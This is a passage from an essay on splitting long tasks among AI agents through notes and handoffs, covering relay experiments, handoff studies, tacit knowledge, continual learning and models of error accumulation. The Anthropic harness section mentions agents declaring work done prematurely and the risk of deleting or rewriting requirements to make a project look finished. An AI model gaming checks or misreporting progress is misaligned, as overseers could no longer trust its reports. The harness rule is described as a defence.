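Ought's relay experiments, which Wentworth cited against problem factorization, made people unusually dependent on written records. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes Relay, the web app used for the experiments, which set a strict time limit on each turn (ten minutes, for example) but let participants divide the problem however they liked. The first player might list three approaches and ask later players to investigate each one and summarize how promising it looked. Another player could then read the summaries and pursue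 the best approach.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an attempt to find out how difficult it is to solve problems by relay. If it had been easy, the organizers might have held team competitions to find the best strategies, but the groups struggled with the problems. The organizers could not tell whether this was because of the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software, and they drew no firm conclusion about the larger question.

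One participant found some problems quick to understand. Others came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and in a few cases reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the full ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when the notes identified a next step that made sense by itself. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

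A growing record can bring a relay to a halt. Suppose each turn lasts ten minutes, and each player adds notes that take every later player one minute to read. The first player has ten minutes to work on the problem, the second has nine, and the eleventh has none. The relay therefore produces at most 55 minutes of work, however many people join. With 20-minute turns and the same notes, the maximum is 210 minutes, so doubling the length of a turn nearly quadruples the work. The relay can continue indefinitely only if somebody keeps the record short. If the notes never take more than three minutes to read, every player in the ten-minute relay has at least seven minutes to work.

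### Progress files and fresh sessions

Anthropic had similar problems when its agents worked on software that was too large for one context window. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes the scaffold Anthropic developed in response, which it tested by having agents build a copy of its own chat website. Without this scaffold, agents tended to attempt the whole website at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next session had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later, an agent might see that a good deal of the website already worked and declare the job done. Compaction alone did not solve these problems.

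In Anthropic's solution, the first session only prepares the project. The agent writes a script that starts the website, a progress file, and a list of features the finished product must have. The list for the chat website had more than 200 features, such as letting a user open a new chat, type a question and see the answer. Every feature starts out marked as failing. Later agents are told to change only this mark, so that they don't make the project look finished by deleting or rewriting a requirement.

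Each later session starts with an empty context window. The agent reads the progress file and the history of saved changes, starts the website and checks that its basic functions still work. It then chooses one unfinished feature, builds it and tests it in a browser as a user would. Before the session ends, the agent saves the code with a description of the change and updates the progress file.

The feature list gives every session a clear next step that fits within one turn, which the relay participant often lacked. It suits a website well because many features are fairly independent and an agent can test each one in a browser. Such a list would be much harder to write for a research project, where one result determines what to try next. Anthropic's account describes engineering experience without a controlled comparison, so it does not show how much each file contributes.

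### Taking over interrupted code

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured the value of notes directly. The study used 75 tasks from the 15-minute to four-hour difficulty bands of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with tests that determine whether a repair works. An agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B began each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This gave 181 half-finished states of the code. A successor agent took over from each state four times, with the same code but different information about the earlier work each time.

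| What the successor received besides the code and the task | Typical length of first prompt (characters) | Median number of events | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,200 | 99 | 46.4% |
| The full record of the earlier agent's work | 87,000 | 41 | 52.5% |
| A summary in ordinary prose | 9,800 | 53 | 51.4% |
| Notes under fixed headings | 10,000 | 55 | 50.8% |

These results are for successors that used the same Qwen model. An event is an action by the agent or a result from one of its tools, so the table shows that short notes saved the successor almost half its effort. They also cut the total text it processed by 60% or more, not counting the text processed to write the notes. Two other models, Gemma and Devstral, also saved effort when they took over from Qwen.

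Notes had less effect on whether the successor solved the task. In 61 of the 181 cases the code was already correct, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases that were simply unfinished, Qwen solved 23.6% with the code alone and 28.2% with a prose summary. Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without them. These models were relatively small, and would probably have failed most of the same tasks even with perfect notes.

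The Qwen successors are also the closest test of compaction, since the same model wrote the notes and read them. They solved 93 tasks with a summary and 95 with the full record, which was about nine times as long at the start. A summary seems to lose very little on tasks of this size.

Successors that received only the code needed the most effort when the earlier agent had already seen a test fail and changed the code in response. The code contained the attempted repair but didn't show which test had failed or why the agent thought the change would help. People in the control rooms avoided handing over at such moments. They usually finished short critical tasks first, and one shuttle controller put off a handoff for several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault. A scaffold could similarly start compaction early enough to let the agent finish its current repair.

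KC and Budathoki also looked at how notes failed. Some summarized the work but omitted the exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next change. Some successors trusted a mistaken interpretation and continued in the wrong direction. Fixed headings did not always help. In one task, notes under fixed headings left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed where another with a prose summary succeeded. In a different task, only the notes under fixed headings led to a solution, because they identified the bug, the relevant test and the earlier agent's doubts about its own repair. Each of these cases is a single run, so the results may be partly due to chance.

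### A poor note and a good one

Suppose that an agent is repairing a booking website. When customers export their bookings to a calendar, some appear on the wrong day. The agent's context window fills up when the repair is half finished, and it leaves this note:

> Fixed the time-zone bug in the calendar export. Most tests pass now. Daylight saving still needs some work, then tidy up.

The word "fixed" is wrong, and "most tests" could mean almost anything. The successor has to find out which files changed, which tests to run and what the trouble with daylight saving is. A better note on the same work would be:

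> Exported bookings appear a day early for customers in Sydney, and the fix is not finished. The export took the date from the stored London time without converting it to the customer's time zone, which I confirmed with a test booking. I changed only `booking_date` in `export/calendar.py`, which now converts the time first. I then ran `pytest tests/test_export.py`, and 11 tests passed and 1 failed. The failing test, `test_clock_change`, expects 5 April but gets 4 April. I suspect that the conversion ignores daylight saving, but I have not checked. I also don't know whether repeat bookings use this function. I tried changing the times in the database, but this broke the monthly invoices, so I undid it. The next step is to check the time difference that `booking_date` uses, then rerun the tests. If the same test still fails, the next person should check how it creates its booking before changing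 more code.

This note takes about a minute to read. It separates what the agent saw from what it only suspects, so the successor knows what still needs checking. The line about the database may save the most work, because the finished code contains no trace of that failed attempt and a new agent could easily repeat it. The last sentence is a small contingency plan, the kind I-PASS requires.

The successor cannot read the note back to its author, but it can run the test command and check for the same single failure. If the result is different, the note is out of date or wrong. KC and Budathoki similarly told their successors to treat notes as historical evidence and to verify important claims.

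### When a weak model hands over to a strong one

The value of a record also depends on who wrote it and who will read it. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs between cheaper, weaker models and more expensive, stronger ones, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. One model began a task from SWE-bench Verified, and the other took over after a set number of steps. The seven switch points were based on how many steps the first model took when working alone on tasks of similar difficulty. About 5% of those solo runs had ended by the earliest point, and about half by the latest. The study tested both directions and four kinds of handoff on all 500 tasks, for a total of 58,000 runs, including those in which a model worked alone.

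The edited code stayed in place in every case. The second model received the full record of the first model's work, a summary by the first model, a summary that it wrote itself after reading the full record, or no record. In the last case, it was told in a short message only that a previous agent had worked on the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
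|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Handoff with full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Handoff with summary by first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Handoff with summary by second model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Handoff with no record | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The percentages are comparable only within a column, because each column covers the tasks that lasted long enough for a handoff to take place. To compare across columns, Ganz and colleagues calculated how much of the strong model's advantage each handoff preserved:

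quality recovery = 100 · (R − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak)

R is the success rate with the handoff, and R_weak and R_strong are the success rates of the two models working alone. A strong model taking over from a weak one did worse with the weak model's full record, recovering 47% of the advantage for Claude and 36% for GPT, compared with 64% and 84% without it. A weak model taking over from a strong one did better with the full record, keeping 50% of the advantage for Claude and 79% for GPT, compared with 28% and 53% without it. The 95% confidence intervals for all four differences in success rate between handoffs with and without the record exclude zero.

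This is probably because a working record contains judgements as well as facts. A strong model's record includes a diagnosis and a plan that the weak model might not have come up with, so the weak model has less to work out. When Ganz and colleagues removed this record, the weak Claude model took 1.6 times as many steps as it did with a summary by the strong model, and the weak GPT model took twice as many. A weak model's record contains misreadings and dead ends that the strong model would probably have avoided, and these may anchor the strong model to a bad approach.

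Another possibility is that the strong model mistook the weak model's work for its own, since nothing in the full record marked the switch between models. The researchers tested this by adding a message that a different model had done the earlier work. Claude's success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%. The content of the record therefore seems to matter more than any confusion about which model produced it.

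A long record is also expensive, because the model processes it again at every step. For Claude, each step after a handoff from a weak model to a strong one cost 2.2 times as much with the full record as with a summary by the weak model. With the full record, the average task cost $1.61, compared with $0.72 if the strong model did everything. Throwing away the weak model's work and starting again with the strong model would have cost $0.90 and solved more tasks. For the GPT models, whose relative prices were different, a handoff with the full record cost $0.36, less than the $0.47 for the strong model alone, but it still lost most of the quality.

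A weak model's record can help a stronger model that takes over its work. On difficult questions that required web searches, the strong GPT model recovered 96% of its advantage when it continued from the weak model's full record, and it needed about three fewer steps than if it had started afresh. A fact on a web page is presumably just as useful whoever found it. This suggests that weak subagents should send their orchestrator the evidence they found, with sources it can check, and leave out most of their reasoning. A stronger orchestrator should explain the reasoning behind the work it assigns to them. These recommendations are extrapolations, since the experiment tested models that took over another model's work, not reports between orchestrators and subagents.

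The summaries in this experiment support the earlier impression that compaction loses little on short tasks. In every column, both summaries came within about three percentage points of the full record, and it made no consistent difference which model wrote them. But each run contained only one handoff. A 200-hour project in four-hour turns has 49 of them, and what the first summary omits is gone from all the later ones unless it also exists in a file. (Whether a handoff is worthwhile at all depends on comparing its loss with what the agent would lose by struggling on with an overfull context.)

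### Files that outlast the agent

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested shared files over much longer runs. Its multi-agent system, AiScientist, carries out machine-learning projects that require many rounds of programming and experiments. An orchestrator calls on specialist agents to read the research paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. Each specialist saves the details of its work in shared files and returns only a short summary, so the orchestrator can follow the project without filling its context window.

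The files follow different rules according to their purpose. Agents can add to experiment logs but not overwrite them. Plans and analyses have one current version, with earlier versions still available. Agents overwrite temporary information that nobody will need again. An index lists each file and its purpose. Each agent starts from this index and opens only the files its assignment requires. The record can therefore keep growing without taking up more and more of each agent's time, as the ten-page documents in the relay did.

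In one 23-hour run, AiScientist completed 74 rounds of experiments, without human help, on a program that detects insults in text. The program's score rose from 0.903 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The best result improved 18 times, so the system was still building on earlier work late in the run.

To test how much the files mattered, Chen and colleagues removed the file-sharing system and repeated two sets of tasks with the model GLM-5. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning research from scratch, the average score fell from 33.7 to 27.3. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of competition-style tasks, the share of runs that earned a medal fell from 82% to 50%.

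Without the files, the agents still produced valid entries and won about as many bronze medals, but far fewer silver and gold ones. An agent can build a first working version with little knowledge of the project's history, but to improve on it, the agent has to know what earlier agents tried and why it failed. Qwen's successors also missed this knowledge most when they took over after a failed test.

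Specialists read the files both to resume their own earlier work and to learn what other specialists have found. Removing the files interfered with both uses, so the experiment's result could reflect handoff loss over time, poor reports between agents, or both. It is still stronger evidence for premise 3 than the experiments with a single handoff, because the agents had to keep using one another's records for up to a day.

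## Knowledge that stays with the worker

AiScientist's shared files supported a day of continuous work, but they held only what its agents had written down. An employee who spends years on a project learns a great deal that is never written down. Premise 3 therefore also depends on how much of this unwritten knowledge a long project needs, and on whether workers who don't stay on the project can do the work without it.

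### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what a worker knows and uses but has not written down and perhaps cannot write down. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't say how they recognize it. Cyclists stay upright by steering in the direction they are falling, but few can state this rule, and a beginner who memorizes it still can't ride.

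Much of the knowledge people call tacit has simply never been written down. For example, a programmer may know that the monthly invoices fail if anyone restarts the server on the first of the month. She could record this in one sentence, but nobody has asked. She may also sense that a proposed change will cause trouble well before she can explain why. She can record her verdict on that change, but not a rule that would let a newcomer judge the next one. The newcomer probably has to learn that judgement through practice, preferably beside someone who already has it.

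### Naur's argument about programs

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur believed that software depends mainly on knowledge that notes cannot convey. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with the activity it serves. He called this understanding a theory and considered the code and documentation secondary.

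Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory can do something well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, someone must not only know that force equals mass times acceleration, but also understand how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognize similar cases. Similarly, a programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is written as it is, and how best to change it when the world changes.

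Naur based his view on two cases. In one, a group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) that another group had written. The new group received the code, full documentation, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original group. Even so, several of its major proposals for adding features ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

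The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and training, but they regularly had problems that the experienced group could easily solve.

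Naur argued that to change a program well, a programmer has to see which of its existing features a new demand resembles. No list of criteria can capture this resemblance, just as none can capture what makes two faces or two tunes alike. Documents therefore cannot contain the whole theory, and a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run, but nobody can respond intelligently when asked to change it. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh. By this standard, a program written by AI agents would die when a scaffold cleared the last context window that held its theory.

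But Naur's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. Even if no set of rules can express a skill at spotting similarities, a reader may be able to acquire the theory from documents by drawing on their own skills. An experienced compiler writer who opens an unfamiliar compiler already knows a good deal about what compilers have in common. Naur also softened his claim almost at once, warning that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and conflicts with parts of the code. This implies that a new team can form *some* theory, and for many projects a different theory would be good enough. *Holding A Theory*, an essay on Naur's paper, describes an alternative its author had at first expected to find in the paper, which is that the program's own structure reflects the theory. If so, a careful reader could recover much of the theory from the code.

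### After the original team has gone

Other programmers later took over Naur's compiler without any guidance from its original authors. About ten years later, one of those authors learned that the original structure was still visible, but that a mass of unrelated additions had made it ineffective. The project had survived for a decade without the people who understood it best, while its quality declined. This is only one case, and the judgement came from a member of the group that had designed the structure. Programs also deteriorate while their authors are still in charge, so the change of staff may not explain all of the decline.

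A more severe case involved Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and needed more two decades later. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process existed and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. A new team rebuilt the process, but the product was not good enough. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the finished material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even excellent notes from them would not have mentioned it.

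After years of delay, the new team succeeded by experimenting as well as reading. Both cases suggest that Naur was wrong to call revival impossible, though he was right to expect it to be expensive. Fogbank also shows that a working process can preserve knowledge that none of the workers have. A team of agents may likewise lose less knowledge if its scaffold keeps the tests, settings and tools exactly as they were, so that new agents don't have to rebuild them from a description.

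### What continuity is worth

Some surgeons operate at several hospitals, which makes it possible to separate general skill from knowledge of a particular workplace. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) measured heart surgeons' performance by patient deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The main result, quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist (2009), was that surgeons performed significantly better at a hospital when they had recently done more operations there, but not when they had done more elsewhere.

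These surgeons kept their training and memories when they moved between hospitals, but the benefit of recent practice at one hospital largely did not carry over to the next. Huckman and Pisano had preliminary evidence that this benefit came from familiarity with a hospital's assets. If that means knowing where the equipment is and how it behaves, a good file could supply much of it. A file would be less useful if the benefit comes from working smoothly with particular nurses and anaesthetists.

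The type of experience matters too. *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* followed 71 surgeons through more than 6,500 operations in the ten years after a new procedure came into use. Experience with that exact procedure improved their performance more than experience with related ones, but it transferred less well to other hospitals.

Familiarity also seems to help software teams. *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) examined projects at an Indian software services firm. It measured familiarity by the average number of times each pair of team members had worked together before. More familiar teams performed better, as did teams whose members had spent more years in a particular role. Members' years at the firm had no consistent relation to performance. These are correlations, and managers may have kept together teams that were already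 doing well.

Organizations can also forget. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They treated a shipyard's knowledge as a stock that grows with production and shrinks with time:

K_t = λ · K_(t−1) + q_t

K_t is the stock of knowledge in month t, q_t is that month's output, and λ is the share of the previous month's stock that survives. A conventional learning curve assumes that λ equals one, so nothing is lost. With a λ of 0.75, within the range Argote and colleagues estimated, a shipyard that stopped production for a year would keep only about 3% of its stock. Peter Thompson (2007) reanalysed the programme with better data and found much slower forgetting.

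Staff turnover in these shipyards was very high, but it did not explain the forgetting that Argote and colleagues measured. This may be because the shipyards had divided the work into simple, standardized jobs that newcomers could learn quickly. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, found similar evidence in four years of data from a retail chain's American stores. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service, but turnover did no measurable harm in stores whose managers kept closely to the standard procedures.

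Procedures can therefore replace experienced staff in routine work, although managers who enforce procedures may also be better managers in other ways. Heart surgery has many procedures too, yet continuity still mattered there. An airliner project includes both kinds of work, and a team of temporary workers would probably handle routine rivet inspections much better than a first attempt at a new wing.

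### What an agent loses when it stops

A scaffold can replace an AI agent with almost no loss of knowledge, which no employer can do with an employee. This difference helps the argument from organizations. Every copy of a model has the same skills from training, including any that nobody could put into words. Everything an agent has learned about a particular project came through its context window, so if a scaffold saves that context and loads it into another copy of the same model, the copy is in practically the same position as the original.

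Agents of this kind therefore take no tacit knowledge with them when they stop. Their successors lose information because the full record is too long to keep, or because a different model has to read it. The problem that Polanyi and Naur described still arises, but earlier, because an agent whose model never changes may never develop a long-serving employee's understanding.

### The tag-team test

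A comment under *A Bear Case*, a pessimistic essay from March 2025 whose forecasts AI progress has in several respects overtaken, proposes a useful test. The commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, imagines that Alice has been working on a long task. Her employer fires her without warning and replaces her with Bob, a bright generalist off the street. If Bob can carry on smoothly after very little time with Alice or her notes, whenever the switch happens, the task is "tag-team-able". Premise 3 amounts to the claim that long projects pass this test. (The decomposed time horizon turns it into a measurement, by asking how long each Bob would need to stay.)

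The commenter expected future models to manage tag-team-able tasks, including long ones, but did not think these would be enough for transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who build a new system or company accumulate many ideas that make sense only together, such as who is who, what odd constraints apply, and how one part of the software depends on another. None of this is on the internet, so a model has to hold it in its context window. The commenter expected models to do worse as these connected details multiply. People take in such details more slowly than models in the first few minutes, but their understanding keeps growing for months.

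One reader tentatively replied that tag-team-able tasks might already be enough to speed up AI research considerably. The commenter's distinction would still hold, but it would be less reassuring, since faster research could produce models without the limitation. The essay's author doubted that the category would be very useful in practice, because even if a task is tag-team-able in principle, the worker has to know which information to keep and which to discard at every step, and that may itself require a deep understanding of the project.

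Another answer is that Bob is the wrong stand-in for an AI agent. Some forecasters point out that agents are already far better than people at understanding a complicated situation, as long as someone has written it down reasonably clearly. Agents may also become unusually good at writing such records for each other. Players in Ought's relays could lose a whole ten-minute turn to reading a document that an agent could take in within seconds, so a task that fails the test with human workers might pass it with agents. However, fast reading only helps with knowledge that somebody has written down, which still leaves open whether agents can build up an understanding of a project over time.

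### Can notes take the place of learning?

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without losing what one already knows. Many researchers consider its absence a serious obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In the human brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly while the neocortex changes gradually. A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers set during training, which ordinarily stay fixed while it works. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who can follow a conversation and even learn during it, but forget it by the next day.

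Memory files may be an adequate substitute. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that they will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, as models get better at writing notes and at finding information in long contexts. The essay points out that such memories work the same way as compaction. It also describes a typical failure, in which Kimi K2.5 tended to treat any note at the start of its context as important and kept bringing up an irrelevant one that Claude ignored.

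Byrnes thinks that even better notes could not replace knowledge that stays with the worker. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines developers training a model on text from which they have removed all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

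His argument starts from how a model reads. It produces text one token at a time, and for each token it passes the whole context through a fixed number of layers, each building on the earlier ones. Textbooks explain unfamiliar concepts in terms of other unfamiliar concepts. A reader cannot understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and cannot understand that without understanding matrices. The model would have to work through this whole chain in a single pass, then do it again for the next token with the same weights. Any notes it wrote would be more text that it did not understand. A student's brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that was gibberish in the first week makes sense a month later. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they would not save her much of that month's study.

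A critic in the same discussion answered that writing removes the limit. Once the later layers have worked something out, the model can write it down as a short explanation, which the early layers can use on the next pass. With the right training, a model might learn to write explanations suited to how it reads, try several, and notice when it has not understood. The critic agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought further scaling might plausibly change this. A commenter on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* makes a related point about the quality of records, saying that a million graduate students' raw lab notebooks would not turn a schoolchild into a great scientist, but that people can work such notes up into papers, reviews and textbooks.

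According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment. The critic's other reply, which matters more for the argument from organizations, was that AI research may require little learning of the kind Byrnes has in mind, because it draws on fields such as statistics and machine learning whose concepts are already well developed. Most jobs also draw on well-developed concepts. An engineer who joins an aircraft manufacturer does not have to reinvent linear algebra, but does have to learn how the company applies familiar ideas. Byrnes expects models to have trouble with this kind of learning too, because a large private codebase is full of connected details that appear nowhere in their training. METR's contractors had a similar disadvantage, and they repaired its software much more slowly than the maintainers even though they could learn as they worked.

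### Agents that learn at work

Experiments can at least show how much agents gain from experience of a workplace. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning through the context with learning through the weights. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings. In one setting it repaired faulty queries to a single database, and in another it fixed problems in a single software library. The tasks in each setting came one after another, so what the agent learned about the database could help it with later queries. It made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

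Without any learning, the agent succeeded in 28.8% of attempts on average. Adding records of its earlier attempts and their results to its context raised this to 49.4% with the best method of choosing records. Also updating the weights by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) raised it to 51.6%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from text, which could have given another copy of the model the same advantage. This is good evidence for premise 3, at least for the kind of knowledge these tasks reward, such as how a database is organized.

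With earlier attempts in its context, the agent looked up less information and finished sooner, but it often failed to inspect the current task or check its work. Reinforcement learning partly restored the inspection and checking without bringing back the extra look-ups. The small further gain from this training may therefore have come from using the earlier attempts more carefully.

These conditions favoured learning from text. No setting had more than 44 tasks, and a grader reported the result of every attempt, which few employers could do. *Learning, Fast and Slow* maintains that learning in context is quick and takes little compute but typically cannot match the gains from changing the model's weights, although changing them may make the model forget other things. Changing the weights might become more worthwhile over months of work, when the records no longer fit in the context window.

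Opinions also differ on how well agents learn in ordinary use. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that agents with fixed weights can learn enough from the feedback their normal work produces. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that current agents cannot improve reliably from experience over long deployments. Both may be right, because an agent can receive useful feedback and still store the wrong lessons or fail to recall the right ones.

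*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on work closer to an office job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments for one role. Later assignments draw on earlier ones, for example by relying on files the agent produced or preferences the user expressed. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The agents' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could keep memories and reusable skills from one task to the next.

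The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. It got these results with feedback and one chance to revise after a failed submission. This help raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and scaffold.

These scores look worse than they are, because an agent that fails the first assignment also forfeits the other four. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete about 24% of the tasks, close to the best system's results. An agent that did not improve within a task could therefore produce these totals, but so could one that improved while the assignments became harder at a similar rate. Running the same agent with its memory erased before each assignment, but with the necessary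 files left in place, would help to show which happened.

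## How errors accumulate and how checks catch them

A long project contains hundreds of assignments, and an agent may fail any of them. Good notes don't help if the work they describe is wrong. Premise 4 therefore requires workers to catch errors faster than they accumulate. How fast errors accumulate depends on how an agent's chance of success falls as its task gets longer.

### The constant-hazard model

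The simplest assumption is that the risk of failure never changes. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, an agent with a 50% time horizon of T completes a task of length t with probability

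S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The horizon then behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This pattern would arise if a task were a long chain of small steps and any failed step made the whole task fail. It would also suggest that agents seldom recover from their own mistakes.

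The model fits METR's data fairly well. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged that the model's curve fitted six agents about as well overall as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he made no formal comparison. The curve fitted people less well. People succeeded on about half of tasks 1.5 hours long, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their measured rate was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, but the data also mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

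### Does the hazard change during a task?

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k equals one, this is Ord's model. When k is below one, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early stages becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton estimated k to be below one for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped his assumption of a constant hazard. But Hamilton's curve fitted the data no better than METR's, and the two give very different predictions for very short and very long tasks. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under Hamilton's curve as under METR's.

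A falling curve can also mislead, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent had a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, it would complete 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. The hazard would seem to almost vanish after ten hours, even though it stays constant within each task, because the agent would already have failed nearly all the hard tasks, leaving almost only easy ones.

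In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that a curve like METR's can never rule out a hazard that rises during a task, and used repeated runs to look for one. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the chance that both attempts succeed should equal the chance of succeeding once at the two-hour task. The single task with the same chance of success would be longer than two hours if the hazard falls during a task, and shorter than two hours if it rises.

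No model in METR's public records showed clear signs of a falling hazard. For the five models with the longest horizons in the older of two data releases, the hazard appeared to rise, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer release, this pattern disappeared among the leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. The analysis also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. If the pattern is real, mistakes may be compounding, or the tasks that take people longest may be harder for agents than their length suggests. Telling these apart would require running the same task at several lengths. A constant hazard is still a reasonable working assumption because the evidence for a rising or falling one is weak.

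### Errors that lead to more errors

The hazard can rise when an agent imitates its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a simple task. Each model had a list of common words with a number beside each one. On every turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error.

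The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors a model had in its context, the more new ones it made. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when all the earlier turns were correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. This is probably because a language model learns to continue a text in the way that best fits it, and another mistake fits a text that is already full of them.

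Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents use reasoning models, so the effect may matter less for them. Removing earlier turns from the context helped the models that did not reason. This favours dividing the work among agents, since each new agent starts without its predecessor's mistakes in its context. Dividing the work does not help when the mistake is in the notes or code that the new agent receives.

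### Checking a 1,000-hour project

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 27 hours, the longest METR reported for public models in November 2026, and a project would take a person 1,000 hours. With a constant hazard, the agent working alone finishes the project with probability 2^(−1000/27), or about 2^−37, which is less than one chance in 100 billion.

An orchestrator now splits the project into 125 pieces of eight hours each. Each piece succeeds with probability 2^(−8/27) = 0.814, so all of them succeed with probability 0.814^125, which is 2^−37 again. On average about 23 pieces fail, and nobody knows which. Splitting the project doesn't by itself change the probability of success, but it creates 125 points at which somebody could check for mistakes.

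Next, add a check after each piece. The check always passes good work and catches a share c of bad work. An agent redoes each piece until it passes. If q = 0.814 is the chance that an attempt is good, there are three possible results:

- The piece is good and passes, with probability q.
- The piece is bad but passes anyway, with probability (1 − q)(1 − c).
- The piece is bad and the check catches it, with probability (1 − q)c, so the agent tries again.

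Since the attempts continue until something passes, the chance that an accepted piece is good is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c))

If a check catches 90% of bad pieces, the chance that an accepted piece is good is 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.0186) = 0.978. The project succeeds if all 125 accepted pieces are good, and the chance of that is 0.978^125, or about 6%. With a check that catches 99% of bad pieces, the same calculation gives a 75% chance of success.

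| Bad pieces caught | Accepted pieces that are good | Chance that the project succeeds | Average attempts per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 2^−37 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 6% | 1.20 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 75% | 1.23 |
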